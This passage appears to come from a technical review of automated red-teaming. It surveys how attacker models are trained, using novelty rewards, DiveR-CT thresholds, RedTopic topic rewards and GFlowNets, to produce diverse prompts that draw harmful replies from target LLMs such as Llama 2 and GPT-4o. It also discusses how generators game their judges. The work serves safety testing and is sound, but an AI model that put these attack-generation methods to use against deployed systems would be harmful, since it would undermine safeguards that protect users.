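The goals influenced the attacks less than the design suggests, at least for unsafe replies, where the success reward was the average of the goal's criterion and a general moderation classifier. By the goals' criteria, the attacker without repeated attempts succeeded only 15% of the time, and the two attackers with repeated attempts only 3%. They had mostly learned to trigger the classifier and ignore the goal. Averaging encourages this because an attack that satisfies only the classifier still gets half of the success reward. Multiplying the two scores would have removed that incentive, but it might have left the attacker with too little reward to learn from.

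Beutel and colleagues then tested the parts separately, with one run each. With the grading rules alone, the attacker ended up close to the one trained only for success, whereas similarity to the example raised diversity considerably. So on this task, most of the variety probably came from staying near a varied list of texts. The injection results are better evidence that the goals help, because there the criterion was the only measure of success.

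Attacks can also repeat each other within each separate goal. The attackers that didn't make repeated attempts tended to reuse a few tactics whatever the goal, and Tava's attackers narrowed their range of attacks within each assigned goal.

A longer list of goals doesn't obviously fix this. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) had a language model write specific examples and a grading rubric for each goal, producing 36,220 training prompts. Their trained attacker succeeded more often than the untrained one, even on kinds of goal absent from its training, but its attacks on any one goal were on average slightly less diverse. OpenAI has since moved to much larger training runs. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) vary the goal, the task, and the surrounding files and tools, and train the attacker against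 a population of targets. They describe earlier trained attackers, including the one from 2024, as limited to narrow goals and few environments. They also want a strong attacker to produce different styles of attack for the same goal, which a list of goals can't require.

### Finding the hard topics

Most entries on a varied list will be easy for a good model. A tester can recover some difficulty by first finding out which entries are hard. *Searching for Difficult-to-Translate Test Examples at Scale* (Xu, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, in which a gambler with a limited number of pulls tries to find the slot machines that pay best. Each topic is a machine, and each pull consists of finding a web text of 20 to 40 words about the topic, translating it and scoring the translation. The difficulty is 100 minus the score.

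A language model made the list by splitting science, business, law, education and culture into narrower and narrower subjects, until there were about 3,200 topics. The best search method, called *epsilon-greedy*, repeats a simple choice until the budget runs out:

1. With probability $\varepsilon$, set to 0.7, draw a text from a topic it has not tried yet.
2. Otherwise, draw another text from the topic with the highest average difficulty so far, unless that topic has reached a cap.

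It then returns the topics with the highest averages. Without a cap, a search can use its whole budget on a topic that is only moderately hard.

After 4,500 draws, fewer than two per topic, the search had found topics within 0.1 points of the hardest on the list. Drawing 25 texts from every topic would have taken about 80,000. Xu and colleagues estimate that $104 of searching finds ten topics with an average difficulty of 19.7, while random sampling reaches only 18.2 for $10,403. (They extrapolated the expensive runs from simulated data.)

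The hardest topic was the difference between prisons and jails, at 39.5. The hardest section of the 2025 WMT test set averaged 17.3, and its texts were much longer. One passage explained that jails hold people briefly and prisons hold them for long sentences, but its Czech translation used *věznice* for both.

The other four topics that the paper lists as most challenging are leases, future interests in property, moving a case from state to federal court, and victim impact statements. All five topics are in law, even though the list covered five broad subjects, because the search maximizes the average difficulty of the chosen topics and does not reward variety. Searching each subject separately and taking the hardest topics from each would be an easy fix, but it would lower the average difficulty somewhat.

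The search can also pick topics that seem hard only because the judge scores them inaccurately. More draws average out random errors, but if the judge consistently misreads legal terms, a legal topic will look hard however often the search returns to it. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this risk but treat the judge's scores as correct.

Topics that are hard for one translation system seem to be hard for others too. Out of about 3,200 topics, the ten hardest for Gemini 2.5 Pro had an average rank of 10 for Google Translate and 31 for Gemma 3. Difficulty was less consistent between languages. The ten hardest topics for German had an average rank of 345 for Chinese.

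### Letting a model propose the topics

A bandit can only choose from the list it starts with. Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2025), in *AutoBencher*, let a language model extend the list as it learns what is hard. In each round, GPT-4 proposes five topic descriptions and writes 50 questions for each. For subjects like history it works from Wikipedia articles that the tested model can't see, so it can ask questions it might not have been able to answer itself. The next prompt contains all the earlier topics with the tested model's accuracy on each, and asks for harder ones. After eight rounds, AutoBencher returns the description with the highest value of

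$$J = \text{novelty} + \text{difficulty} + 10 \times \text{separation}.$$

Difficulty is the error rate of the best model tested. Separation is the average distance of the models' accuracies from their mean. Novelty is high when older benchmarks poorly predict how models rank on the new one. Topics in history, economics or science must also be important, which means their Wikipedia articles have at least 500,000 views. One run cost about $15.

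Giving GPT-4 feedback on past accuracies makes AutoBencher's questions much harder. In history, the best model got 10% of questions wrong on existing human-made tests, 26% on AutoBencher's questions when GPT-4 wasn't given past accuracies, and 44% when it was. In science the figures were 40%, 14% and 48%, so without feedback GPT-4 chose topics that were much too easy. The method doesn't always produce harder tests than people do, though. On multilingual questions, the best model got 11% wrong, compared with 61% on the human-made test.

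Each run returns only one description, such as Fordism or the Permian extinction, which is a problem for a tester who wants variety. Novelty in this formula depends on how models rank, so a set of questions about a single subject can score very well on it. The paper leaves diversity and coverage to future work. Keeping the best ten of the forty descriptions would be an easy first step.

### When every seed gets the same trick

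Zogaj and colleagues gave their rewriter a separate source text for every example, and it collapsed anyway. Its reward for turning text $x$ into rewrite $y$ was

$$r = 1.0\,r_{\text{difficulty}} + 0.8\,r_{\text{meaning}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{acceptable}} + 0.4\,r_{\text{length}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{errors}}.$$

- $r_{\text{difficulty}}$ is five times the drop in estimated translation quality, limited to between −2 and 2.
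- $r_{\text{meaning}}$ is 0.5 if the embeddings of the two texts have a cosine similarity of at least 0.70, and −0.5 otherwise.
- $r_{\text{acceptable}}$ is a classifier's rating of whether the rewrite is grammatical, from −1 to 1.
- $r_{\text{length}}$ is highest when the length stays the same, and −2 if the rewrite is less than half or more than twice as long.
- $r_{\text{errors}}$ falls as a grammar checker finds more mistakes.

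None of these terms compares rewrites of different texts, so a phrase that lowers translation quality wherever it appears can go into every rewrite without a penalty for repetition.

At step 2,000 of training, the rewrites were harder to translate than the originals and still varied. The collapse came over the next 1,500 steps, as the rewrites of one source text show. The original was "This will be the year that Guinness loses its cool. Cheers to that!" At step 2,000, Guinness "gets its mojo whacked" and the toast was "Raise a glass to that!" At step 2,500, the toast was "high-five to that!", and at step 3,000 the whole text was the word "high-five" seven times. The 1,965 repetitions of "high high" came at step 3,500.

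The reward helps explain why the generator moved from a good rewrite of the Guinness text to a string of high-fives. The average estimated quality over the two translation systems was 0.57 for the original, 0.495 for the good rewrite at step 2,000 and 0.265 for the high-fives at step 3,000. The difficulty reward therefore rose from about 0.38 to 1.53, a gain of 1.15. Failing the test of meaning lowers the reward by at most 0.8, and the grammar and length terms apparently didn't offset the rest of the gain.

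The rewrites already showed signs of repetition at step 2,000. "Low key", "real deal" and "dead set" each appeared 27 or 28 times, though none was among the five most common pairs in the original texts. Broader measures did not reveal this repetition, as there were 400 topics, compared with 403 in the originals, and the average chrF similarity between texts had hardly changed. Both measures mostly reflect the seeds, so a tester who uses seeds should also check what the generator added, for example by counting phrases that occur in the rewrites but not in their sources.

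Keeping the generator closer to its seeds made it collapse sooner. In an earlier version, $r_{\text{meaning}}$ kept rising as the similarity approached 1, so the generator made only minimal edits. Perhaps it collapsed sooner because, when only a few words can change, the easiest option is to make the same few word changes to every text.

### Choosing the checkpoint and the judges

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. After step 2,000 the estimated translation quality mostly kept falling, so a trainer who picked the checkpoint with the lowest score would have chosen the collapsed generator. Zogaj and colleagues also tracked naturalness, grammar, length, topics and common word pairs, and by inspection chose the last checkpoint before these got worse. A stricter rule would set a minimum for diversity before training and then take the checkpoint with the hardest examples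 among those that meet it.

They chose the checkpoint using the same texts they had trained on, which could have inflated its results. But it also lowered the average COMET score, an automatic estimate of translation quality, from 0.74 to 0.54 on the unseen 2024 WMT test set. The number of topics there fell from 381 to 346, so variety held up slightly less well on new texts.

The choice of judge mattered just as much. The team trained four versions of the rewriter. One used Sentinel, which predicts difficulty from the source text alone. The other three used COMET scores for translations by NLLB, Helsinki, or both. Lower scores in the table mean harder texts.

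| Trained against | Sentinel | COMET, NLLB | COMET, Helsinki |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Original texts) | −1.56 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Sentinel | −2.01 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| NLLB | −1.97 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Helsinki | −1.91 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| NLLB and Helsinki | −1.95 | 0.51 | 0.46 |

The version trained on Sentinel produced the texts that Sentinel rated hardest, but both translation systems translated them slightly better than the originals. It had learned to merge each text into one very long sentence, which Sentinel rates as difficult but translation systems can handle. The version trained against both systems produced harder texts for each system than the version trained against that system alone. Averaging the reward across both systems probably helps because a phrase that confuses only one of them gets a lower reward.

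COMET scored the output of both translation systems, so a phrase that it scored too low would earn a reward whichever system translated it. As an independent check, ten native German speakers rated translations into German, which was not used in training. They gave the translated rewrites an average of 41 out of 100 and the translated originals 57.

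## Rewarding the generator for variety

Zogaj and colleagues gave every example its own seed, and their rewriter still collapsed, because nothing in its reward compared one rewrite with another. A novelty term adds that comparison. In its simplest form, the reward for a text $x$ is

$$R(x)=r(x)+\lambda N(x),$$

where $r(x)$ is the judge's score for the target's failure, $N(x)$ measures how different $x$ is from other texts, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much the difference is worth. A KL penalty takes no account of what the generator has already written. A novelty term pays less for each repetition, so a pattern that always works should eventually earn less than an untried one.

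### How much novelty should be worth

Suppose failure scores and novelty both run from 0 to 1, and the generator can write one of three texts:

| Text | Failure score | Novelty | Reward, $\lambda=0$ | Reward, $\lambda=1$ | Reward, $\lambda=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar attack | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.50 |
| New attack | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.40 | 2.60 |
| Harmless oddity | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 2.75 |

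The new attack gets the highest reward when the weight on variety is anywhere between 0.25 and 2.5. Below that range the generator keeps repeating the familiar attack, and above it the generator writes strange texts that the target handles well.

The range of suitable weights depends on the target. If a more robust target lowers the two attacks' failure scores to 0.3 and 0.2, the new attack gets the highest reward only at weights between 0.25 and 0.5. A weight of 1, which worked for the earlier target, now gives the highest reward to the oddity.

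One solution is to reward novelty only when the attack works, for example with $r(x)\,(1+\lambda N(x))$. At $\lambda=3$, the oddity then scores 0.19 and the new attack 2.24, and no weight can reverse their order. The drawback is that if almost no attacks succeed early in training, novelty adds almost nothing to the reward, which then does little to encourage exploration. *CDE* (2025), a method for training language models more generally, caps the bonus relative to the original reward so that the model doesn't trade quality for novelty.

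### New compared with what

Comparing each text only with others in the same batch takes the least compute, but it lets the generator reuse last round's texts without losing any reward, which is the problem R-Diverse set out to fix. Comparing each text with everything the generator has written prevents this, but takes more compute as the history grows. When Beutel and colleagues ran a novelty reward as a baseline, they compared each attack only with those from the last ten batches, so a pattern could earn the full reward again once it had been absent for ten batches.

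The measure of novelty also determines which changes are rewarded. The generator can get the reward by rewording an earlier example if the measure is based on words, or by changing the subject if it is based on embeddings. A topic-based measure gives no reward for new ways of attacking an old topic. A strategy-based measure would, but a model or person would first have to recognize the strategies.

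### Curiosity-driven red teaming

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, brought this kind of reward to safety testing. They borrowed it from older work in reinforcement learning, where programs earn "curiosity" rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations. Their generator maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[r(y)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\lambda_E\log\pi(x\mid z)+\lambda_1B_1(x)+\lambda_2B_2(x)\bigr],$$

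where $z$ is the generator's prompt, $x$ its attack and $y$ the target's reply. The term with $\lambda_E$ is an *entropy bonus*, which rewards randomness by paying more for texts that the generator was unlikely to write. $B_1$ is the negative self-BLEU score, with all earlier attacks as references, and $B_2$ is the negative cosine similarity to those attacks.

The generator was GPT-2 with 137 million parameters, which was very small for the time. In the first task, it added a few words to the opening of a film review to make another copy of GPT-2 continue with something toxic. The novelty rewards clearly raised diversity and kept the success rate about the same as with ordinary reinforcement learning. In the second task, the generator wrote instructions for two instruction-following models, and the novelty rewards raised both diversity and the success rate. Hong and colleagues suspect that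 successful attacks were harder to find in the second task, so a generator that explored more found more of them.

Simpler methods also increased diversity. Raising the KL penalty did so but lowered success. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the generator's choice of words more random, helped too, but a generator trained at a temperature of 2.0 without novelty rewards was still less diverse than one trained at 0.7 with them. The entropy bonus alone raised embedding diversity slightly and didn't change self-BLEU. The word-based reward improved both measures, and combining all three terms gave the most diversity.

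The best-known result is less convincing. Hong and colleagues found 196 prompts that drew toxic replies, according to a classifier, from Llama 2 7B Chat, a model trained to avoid them. The four examples in the main text look like mistakes by the classifier. One prompt is a question, in slightly broken English, about becoming a doctor. Llama 2 politely replies that a language model can't become one, and the classifier gives this reply a 94% probability of being toxic. The classifier counted these harmless examples as successes, so rewarding the generator only for successes wouldn't have removed them.

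Hong and colleagues used the same weights in all their experiments, but they warn that the right weights may depend on the model or task, and that the novelty reward can dominate training if its weight isn't tuned.

### Why an average over the whole history stops working

In *DiveR-CT*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) found a flaw in the embedding reward. They treat the reward as an average over the whole history, so one new text hardly changes it once the history contains thousands of texts. If the generator has written $t$ texts and then nearly copies the last one, the reward changes by at most about $2/(t+1)$.

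For example, suppose the history holds 10,000 texts and the generator finds an unusual one whose average cosine similarity to them is 0.1. Its novelty is 0.9. After a thousand exact copies, the next copy has an average similarity of

$$\frac{10{,}000\times0.1+1{,}000\times1}{11{,}000}\approx0.18,$$

so it still earns 0.82. The generator can repeat itself for a long time at almost full pay. In plots of the embeddings, the attacks from Hong and colleagues' method did drift mostly in one direction.

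Zhao and colleagues instead average over only the 16 most similar earlier texts. Once the generator has produced the same text 16 times, another copy has zero novelty because all 16 texts it is compared with are identical to it.

### Success as a threshold

DiveR-CT's larger change was to maximize diversity instead of success, on the condition that the average failure score stays above a threshold $\tau$. A similar condition keeps the text readable. DiveR-CT argues that a judge's score of 0.96 rather than 0.83 is weak evidence that an attack is worse, and that pursuing the higher score leaves the generator less room to vary its attacks.

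In practice, the generator maximizes

$$N(x)+\mu\,(r(x)-\tau),$$

and the training program adjusts the weight $\mu$ after each batch. If $\bar r$ is the batch's average failure score, the rule is, leaving out a smoothing term,

$$\mu\leftarrow\min\bigl(\mu\,e^{0.2\,\mu\,(\tau-\bar r)},\,10\bigr).$$

With $\tau=0.7$ and $\mu=5$, a batch that averages 0.5 raises the weight on success to 6.1, and one that averages 0.9 lowers it to 4.1. Early in training the attacks mostly fail, so the weight climbs to its cap. Later it oscillates. When the generator meets the threshold, the weight falls and the attacks become more varied but weaker, so the weight rises again. Zhao and colleagues think this oscillation moves the generator away from attacks it has been repeating, though they didn't test this.

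They compared the methods at matched success rates, which few other studies do. Both the generator and the target were versions of GPT-2 trained to follow instructions, and each run produced 512,000 attacks. The figures are averages over three runs, and they measured diversity only over successful attacks. In every column after the ASR, higher values mean more variety. The Vendi score is the paper's rescaled version for embeddings.

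| Method | ASR | One minus self-BLEU | Embedding distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 88.5% | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.010 |
| Hong and colleagues, default weight | 86.8% | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.076 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.9 | 86.9% | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.110 |
| Hong and colleagues, success weight 0.4 | 69.2% | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.084 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.7 | 68.6% | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.123 |
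| Hong and colleagues, success weight 0.3 | 44.4% | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.083 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.5 | 48.5% | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.128 |

The generator trained only for success lost nearly all its variety, and its ASR was less than two points higher than that of the others in its group. The first large gain in diversity therefore barely reduces success, but further gains reduce it much more. Lowering DiveR-CT's threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 cuts ASR by 38 points and raises the Vendi score by only 16%. On these figures, the high threshold looks like the best choice unless the tester can tolerate many failed attempts.

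DiveR-CT has a clear advantage of 45% to 54% over the older method on the Vendi score. Its advantage on mean embedding distance is small, and in the first group it is within the margin of error.

Most of DiveR-CT's advantage seems to come from the threshold. Zhao and colleagues added the nearest-neighbour reward to Hong and colleagues' method, which raised its Vendi score from 0.083 to 0.102, while full DiveR-CT reached 0.128 at about the same success rate. Replacing the nearest neighbours in DiveR-CT with the whole history lowered the score only from 0.123 to 0.117, which could be noise.

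The threshold also makes the success rate easier to set. In the table, the success rate stays within about three points of the chosen threshold. Against two tougher targets, Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct, the older method's success rate fell steeply at its default weight, much as in the three-text example. DiveR-CT maintained its success rate while producing more diverse attacks.

The condition applies to the average, though, so a generator can meet a threshold of 0.7 when 70% of its examples are certain to succeed and 30% fail completely. The generator is rewarded for novelty in the failures too. A tester who needs nearly every example to work should set the threshold high or reward novelty only in the examples that succeed.

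A threshold also doesn't correct the judge's mistakes. Zhao and colleagues rescored the attacks with a second classifier, and DiveR-CT's held up better than those of the other trained attackers. But its listed successes against Llama 2 include a request to call the emergency services sarcastically, with a toxicity score of 76%. The judge also limits which kinds of failure the generator can find. Attacks related to cybersecurity appeared only after the team switched to a judge that covered the subject.

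### Rewarding new topics

A generator can score well on word and embedding diversity while writing about only one subject. *RedTopic* (Ding, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in earlier methods run against GPT-4o. One generator wrote mostly about hackers and another mostly about assassins, yet the assassin stories had nearly as much word-level diversity as the attacks from the paper's own method.

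Their remedy is to measure distance with a safety classifier's internal representation of the attack and the reply, on the theory that a model trained to recognize kinds of harm will represent the topic and ignore the wording. The topic reward is one minus the average cosine similarity to the nearest neighbours in this space. They checked it on existing attack prompts:

| Set of prompts | Ordinary embedding distance | Topic distance |
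|---|---|---|
| One template, many topics (three sets) | 0.21 to 0.27 | 0.11 to 0.15 |
| Many templates, one topic (three sets) | 0.26 to 0.50 | 0.03 to 0.05 |
| Many templates, many topics | 0.56 | 0.16 |

Ordinary embeddings mostly give higher scores to the sets with a single topic. The topic measure ranks the sets correctly with Llama Guard 3 1B, the classifier used in the table, but with either of the two other classifiers that Ding and colleagues tried, the ranges for one topic and many topics overlap.

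RedTopic combines its rewards with harmonic means, $H(a,b)=2ab/(a+b)$, which stay low if either part is low. An attack with a failure score of 0.9 and a topic distance of 0.1 gets a combined score of 0.18. Raising the failure score to 1 barely changes that, but raising the topic distance to 0.2 brings it to 0.33, so the generator gains most by improving whichever part is lower. The method also seeds each attack with an everyday text, such as a Reddit post, and rewards replies that stay close to it. If the wording varies too little, a penalty shrinks the whole reward.

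This combined reward is one of four, alongside readability, a KL penalty and a bonus for unfamiliar words. Ordinary training adds the rewards together first, so the generator may learn to score well on the easy ones, such as readability, but not on the rest. The multi-objective training loop computes a separate advantage for each reward, rescales the advantages to the same spread, and adds them using random weights that it redraws every round.

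The loop mainly made results more consistent between runs, reducing the spread in success rate from 15.9 percentage points to 7.7. Average success rose only from 21.4% to 23.6%, and a score combining success and topic distance barely changed.

Ding and colleagues then added the topic reward to two older methods, DiveR-CT and the curiosity-driven method from Zheng, Wang and colleagues' *CALM*, which audits a model without access to its parameters. They gave the topic reward the same weight as the existing diversity terms. The target in the table is GPT-4o. The last column is the sum of the successful attacks' topic distances, divided by the number of attempts and multiplied by 100.

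| Method | ASR | Topic distance | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiveR-CT | 79.9% | 0.017 | 1.35 |
| DiveR-CT with topic reward | 48.1% | 0.048 | 2.31 |
| CALM | 82.7% | 0.011 | 0.88 |
| CALM with topic reward | 51.8% | 0.036 | 1.88 |
| RedTopic | 23.6% | 0.136 | 3.23 |
| RedTopic without the reward for staying close to the seed | 61.8% | 0.028 | 1.72 |
| RedTopic with broad harm topics as seeds | 6.7% | 0.283 | 1.89 |

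Both older methods' success rates fell by about 31 percentage points, and their topic distance roughly tripled. DiveR-CT's drop is surprising because Ding and colleagues ran it with a threshold of 0.7, which should have kept its success rate near 70%. Perhaps the weight on success reached its cap, or the five judges used in the evaluation were stricter than the single judge used in training.

RedTopic has the best combined score, but less than half the success rate of DiveR-CT with the topic reward. A few successes spread far apart can score higher than many closer together, so the combined score is not the number of distinct topic-level weaknesses found per hundred attempts, as Ding and colleagues describe it. The topic measure also comes from the same classifier that supplied the training reward. A better check is how evenly the successful attacks are spread across twelve standard categories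 of harm. By that measure, RedTopic had 21% more entropy than the other generators that choose their own topics.

Most of RedTopic's variety seems to depend on tying each attack to a different everyday text, as it did for Beutel and colleagues. Without the reward for staying close to the seed (sixth row), RedTopic's topic distance fell from 0.136 to 0.028, even though the generator still earned the topic reward.

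RedTopic's lead was also smaller on some open models. On one of them, CALM had a higher topic distance than RedTopic (0.080 against 0.066) but half the success rate.

### A diversity term that helped once and failed once

Before training, Padmakumar and colleagues had the generator write attacks for all the training prompts. During training, they gave each new attack a higher reward the less it resembled this fixed set on average, and they weighted this reward equally with the reward for success.

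In one configuration, the generator became slightly less successful on the goals it had trained on and more successful on unfamiliar ones. Its successful attacks were also more varied than those of the untrained generator, which wasn't true of the team's other trained generators. In another configuration, which had been the best one without the diversity term, training failed and hardly any attacks worked, even on familiar goals. The two configurations differed in the target, the judge and the length of training. Each was run only once, so the results can't show which difference mattered or whether the failure was due to chance.

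The design has two weaknesses that could contribute. Because the set is fixed, an attack unlike the untrained generator's keeps its full novelty score however often the generator repeats it. The second weakness comes from the training algorithm, GRPO, which divides each group's advantages by their standard deviation. Suppose four attacks on one goal all fail, with novelty scores of 0.60, 0.61, 0.62 and 0.63. Their advantages are then −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, so these tiny differences in novelty affect the generator's training as much as real differences in success would. Lowering the weight on novelty doesn't help, because the division cancels it. Once a generator starts failing on most goals, it may therefore train almost entirely on novelty and struggle to recover. Rewarding novelty only in successful attacks would remove the problem.

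### Random words and different strategies

An entropy bonus needs no history and no measure of similarity, but it rewards the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which can be high even when every attack uses the same strategy. If ten words in an attack each have two equally likely synonyms, the generator can produce 1,024 versions of that attack, with a total entropy of $10\ln2$, or about 6.9. A generator that chooses evenly among four different strategies, with one fixed text for each, has an entropy of only $\ln4$, or about 1.4.

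*Learning to Attack and Defend* applied its bonus for variety only to the first five tokens of each attack, which tend to reveal the strategy, and only while average entropy was below 2. The bonus raised final entropy from 1.02 to 1.60 but lowered the success rate by about 10 points. It added little more than new framings, and nearly all the attacks still placed the request in a harmless-looking fictional or professional setting.

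The bonus was also hard to set. Entropy stayed moderate at a maximum weight of 0.1, but at 0.15 it shot up and the text became incoherent.

A second method, which doesn't use the bonus, rescales the updates for individual tokens so that updates that raise entropy balance updates that lower it. The success rate stayed at 84% and embedding distance at 0.30, the same as with no intervention, and the dominant strategy didn't change.

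*Learning to Attack and Defend* concludes that restoring real variety probably requires a reward defined over strategies. It suggests rewarding attacks whose strategy differs from those in earlier rounds or in the same group, or training the attacker with several different instructions, but tests neither. A simple version of the strategy-based reward might have a language model name the strategy of each successful attack, and reward strategies less if they already account for many successes. The labels would have to be fairly specific, because in Tava's runs the attacks also became more alike within each broad family.

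### Signs of a badly set novelty term

A tester can catch most of these problems during training:

- Diversity rises over all attempts but not over the successful ones. The generator is probably earning its reward from harmless oddities, so the weight is too high for this target.
- The text fills up with invented words or long chains of hyphens. Several attacks that Zhao and colleagues list from the older method look like this (one contains "dishonestantically"). A measure of shared word sequences counts them as new.
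- A second judge, or a person reading the top-scoring examples, finds nothing wrong with the target's replies.
- The average novelty reward stays high while near-copies become more common. The comparison set is then too large, too old or fixed.
- Most groups contain no successes at all. Under GRPO, novelty is then the only thing the generator is learning from.
- Repeated runs with the same settings end at very different success rates.
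- Entropy climbs steeply within a few updates, which in *Learning to Attack and Defend* went with incoherent text.

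## Sampling failures in proportion to reward, and repairing those already found

A novelty term adds a second reward, but training still pushes the generator to maximize the total. Another approach trains the generator to write each text with a probability proportional to its reward, so a failure that scores half as high as the best one still appears half as often.

### What the exponent controls

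Suppose a generator starts out equally likely to write any of three failures, which the judge scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. A generator that maximizes expected reward ends up writing only the first. Proportional sampling divides each score by the total, 1.8. A tester who wants something in between can first raise the scores to a power $a$:

$$p_i=\frac{r_i^{\,a}}{\sum_j r_j^{\,a}}.$$

| Rule | Share of 0.9 | Share of 0.6 | Share of 0.3 | Mean reward | Effective number of failures |
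|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize reward | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.90 | 1.0 |
| Cube the rewards ($a=3$) | 75% | 22% | 3% | 0.82 | 1.9 |
| Proportional ($a=1$) | 50% | 33% | 17% | 0.70 | 2.7 |
| Ignore the judge ($a=0$) | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.60 | 3.0 |

The exponent therefore sets the balance between difficulty and diversity.

This method samples individual texts, though, not failure modes, in proportion to reward. Suppose 900 possible sentences make a translation system fail on one idiom, each with a reward of 0.6, and 100 make it fail on another, each with a reward of 0.9. The rewards total 540 for the first idiom and 90 for the second, so the milder failure gets 86% of the examples just because more sentences trigger it.

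### How a GFlowNet learns the shares

There are too many possible texts to add up all their rewards, but a *generative flow network* (GFlowNet) learns to sample texts in proportion to reward without computing that sum. *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (2021) introduced the idea, and *GFlowState* (2026) gives a short primer.

Each unfinished text is like a junction in a network of pipes. The flow into a junction must equal the flow out, and the flow that reaches a finished text must equal its reward. In the example, 1.8 units enter at the start. If the first two failures begin with "That" and the third with "My", 1.5 units go to "That" and 0.3 to "My". A generator that picks each word in proportion to the flow starts with "That" five times in six. It then chooses between the two endings in the ratio 0.9 to 0.6, so the first failure appears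 $\frac56\times\frac35=50\%$ of the time, which matches its share of the total reward.

Early training methods checked the balance at each junction, so a correction near the end of a text could take many updates to reach the first words. *Trajectory balance* (2022) replaced these checks with one equation for the whole text, at the price of potentially noisier updates:

$$Z\,\prod_{t} p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})=R(x).$$

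The product is the generator's probability of writing the text $x$, $R(x)$ is the reward, and $Z$ is the total flow, which the training program learns as it runs. Each update shrinks the squared gap between the logarithms of the two sides. If the generator writes the best failure 80% of the time, the left side is $1.8\times0.8=1.44$ and the right side is 0.9, so training makes the best failure less likely, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning would keep making it more likely.

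### The first GFlowNet attacker

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, brought GFlowNets to safety testing. Their reward is

$$R(x)=p_{\text{harm}}(x)^{1/\beta}\;p_{\text{ref}}(x)^{1/\gamma},$$

where $p_{\text{harm}}$ is the judge's probability that the target's reply is harmful (averaged on a log scale over several replies) and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model's probability of writing the prompt, which keeps the text fluent.

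When $\gamma=1$, sampling in proportion to this reward gives exactly the KL optimum for a reward of $\log p_{\text{harm}}$. A GFlowNet therefore aims at the same kind of solution, but it can learn from any text, including old texts and deliberately random ones. The exponents can also undo the benefit of proportional sampling. At $\beta=0.1$, the three failures in the example would get 98%, 2% and almost none of the samples.

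Training has two stages:

1. The generator writes new prompts, sometimes at a higher or lower temperature, or reuses old ones from a store.
2. The target answers each new prompt several times, and the judge scores the replies.
3. The update moves the generator and $Z$ towards balance.
4. Every prompt that passes a minimum for both harm and fluency goes into a collection.
5. In the second stage, a fresh copy of the starting model learns to imitate the collection, with every prompt counting equally.

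Lee and colleagues trained attackers against Gemma 2B, a small Google model, then tried the attackers' prompts on ten other models. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Method | Success on Gemma 2B | Success on the other ten |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, success only | 98% | 0% on nine, 91% on one |
| Reinforcement learning with novelty bonuses | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet, first stage only | 12% | 4% to 44% |
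| GFlowNet, both stages | 85% | 23% to 77% |

The generator trained only for success wrote nearly the same prompt every time, so its prompts worked either almost always or never on any other model.

The second stage accounts for most of the success. It treats everything above the thresholds alike, much as DiveR-CT does, instead of sampling in proportion to reward. Lee and colleagues added it because the first stage alone was very sensitive to $\beta$. Depending on the setting, the generator lost either much of its diversity or much of its success. With the second stage, both held up across the values they tried. Against Llama 2 7B Chat, it added about two hours to nearly 42 hours of first-stage training.

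Ozcam, Onen and colleagues (2026) repeated the method with newer small models in *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*. Success rose from 8% to 79%, and the average similarity between attacks fell from 0.62 to 0.54. The baseline generator had only imitated existing attacks, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of proportional sampling from the effect of any training against a target.

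### Why the training was unstable

Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, found that a GFlowNet attacker could still collapse. Of its 1,024 attacks, 94% succeeded, but the successes formed only about 18 clusters of similar texts. They attribute the collapse to noisy rewards and to the learned $Z$, which is very hard to estimate over so many possible texts.

Their main fix compares two texts at a time. If both sides of the balance equation hold for $x$ and $y$, dividing one equation by the other cancels $Z$, which leaves the loss

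$$\left[\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi(y)}-\log\frac{R(x)}{R(y)}\right]^2,$$

where $\pi$ is the generator's probability for a whole text. A failure with reward 0.9 should appear three times as often as one with reward 0.3, whatever the total is. Kwon and colleagues prove that this doesn't change the optimum. Let $f=\log\pi-\log R$. The average loss over pairs is twice the variance of $f$, so it reaches zero only if $f$ is the same for every text, which means that $\pi$ is proportional to $R$.

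They also ignore pairs whose rewards are too close, by default those within a factor of about 1.65. In the example, this drops the comparison between 0.9 and 0.6. Both are still compared with 0.3, and those two comparisons determine all three shares. The optimum is unchanged as long as the remaining comparisons link all the texts, directly or through other texts.

The last change concerns fluency. The judge gave meaningless strings scores of around 0.2 to 0.3, and because such strings vastly outnumber fluent attacks, a generator that sampled in exact proportion to these scores would write mostly nonsense. Lee and colleagues' fluency term prevents this but penalizes disfluency too heavily. In one of their tables, three prompts get nearly the same harm score, but the logarithm of the fluency term ranges from −26 to −88, so the generator should write the most fluent of the three more than $10^{26}$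 times as often as the least fluent. Kwon and colleagues instead use a filter that gives a text no reward if its seven least likely tokens are too improbable on average. Otherwise, fluency has no effect.

The team added the changes one at a time:

| Version | Clusters of successful attacks | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Learned $Z$, original fluency term | 14 | – |
| Learned $Z$, fluency filter | 67 | 86% |
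| Pairwise loss, fluency filter | 108 | 83% |
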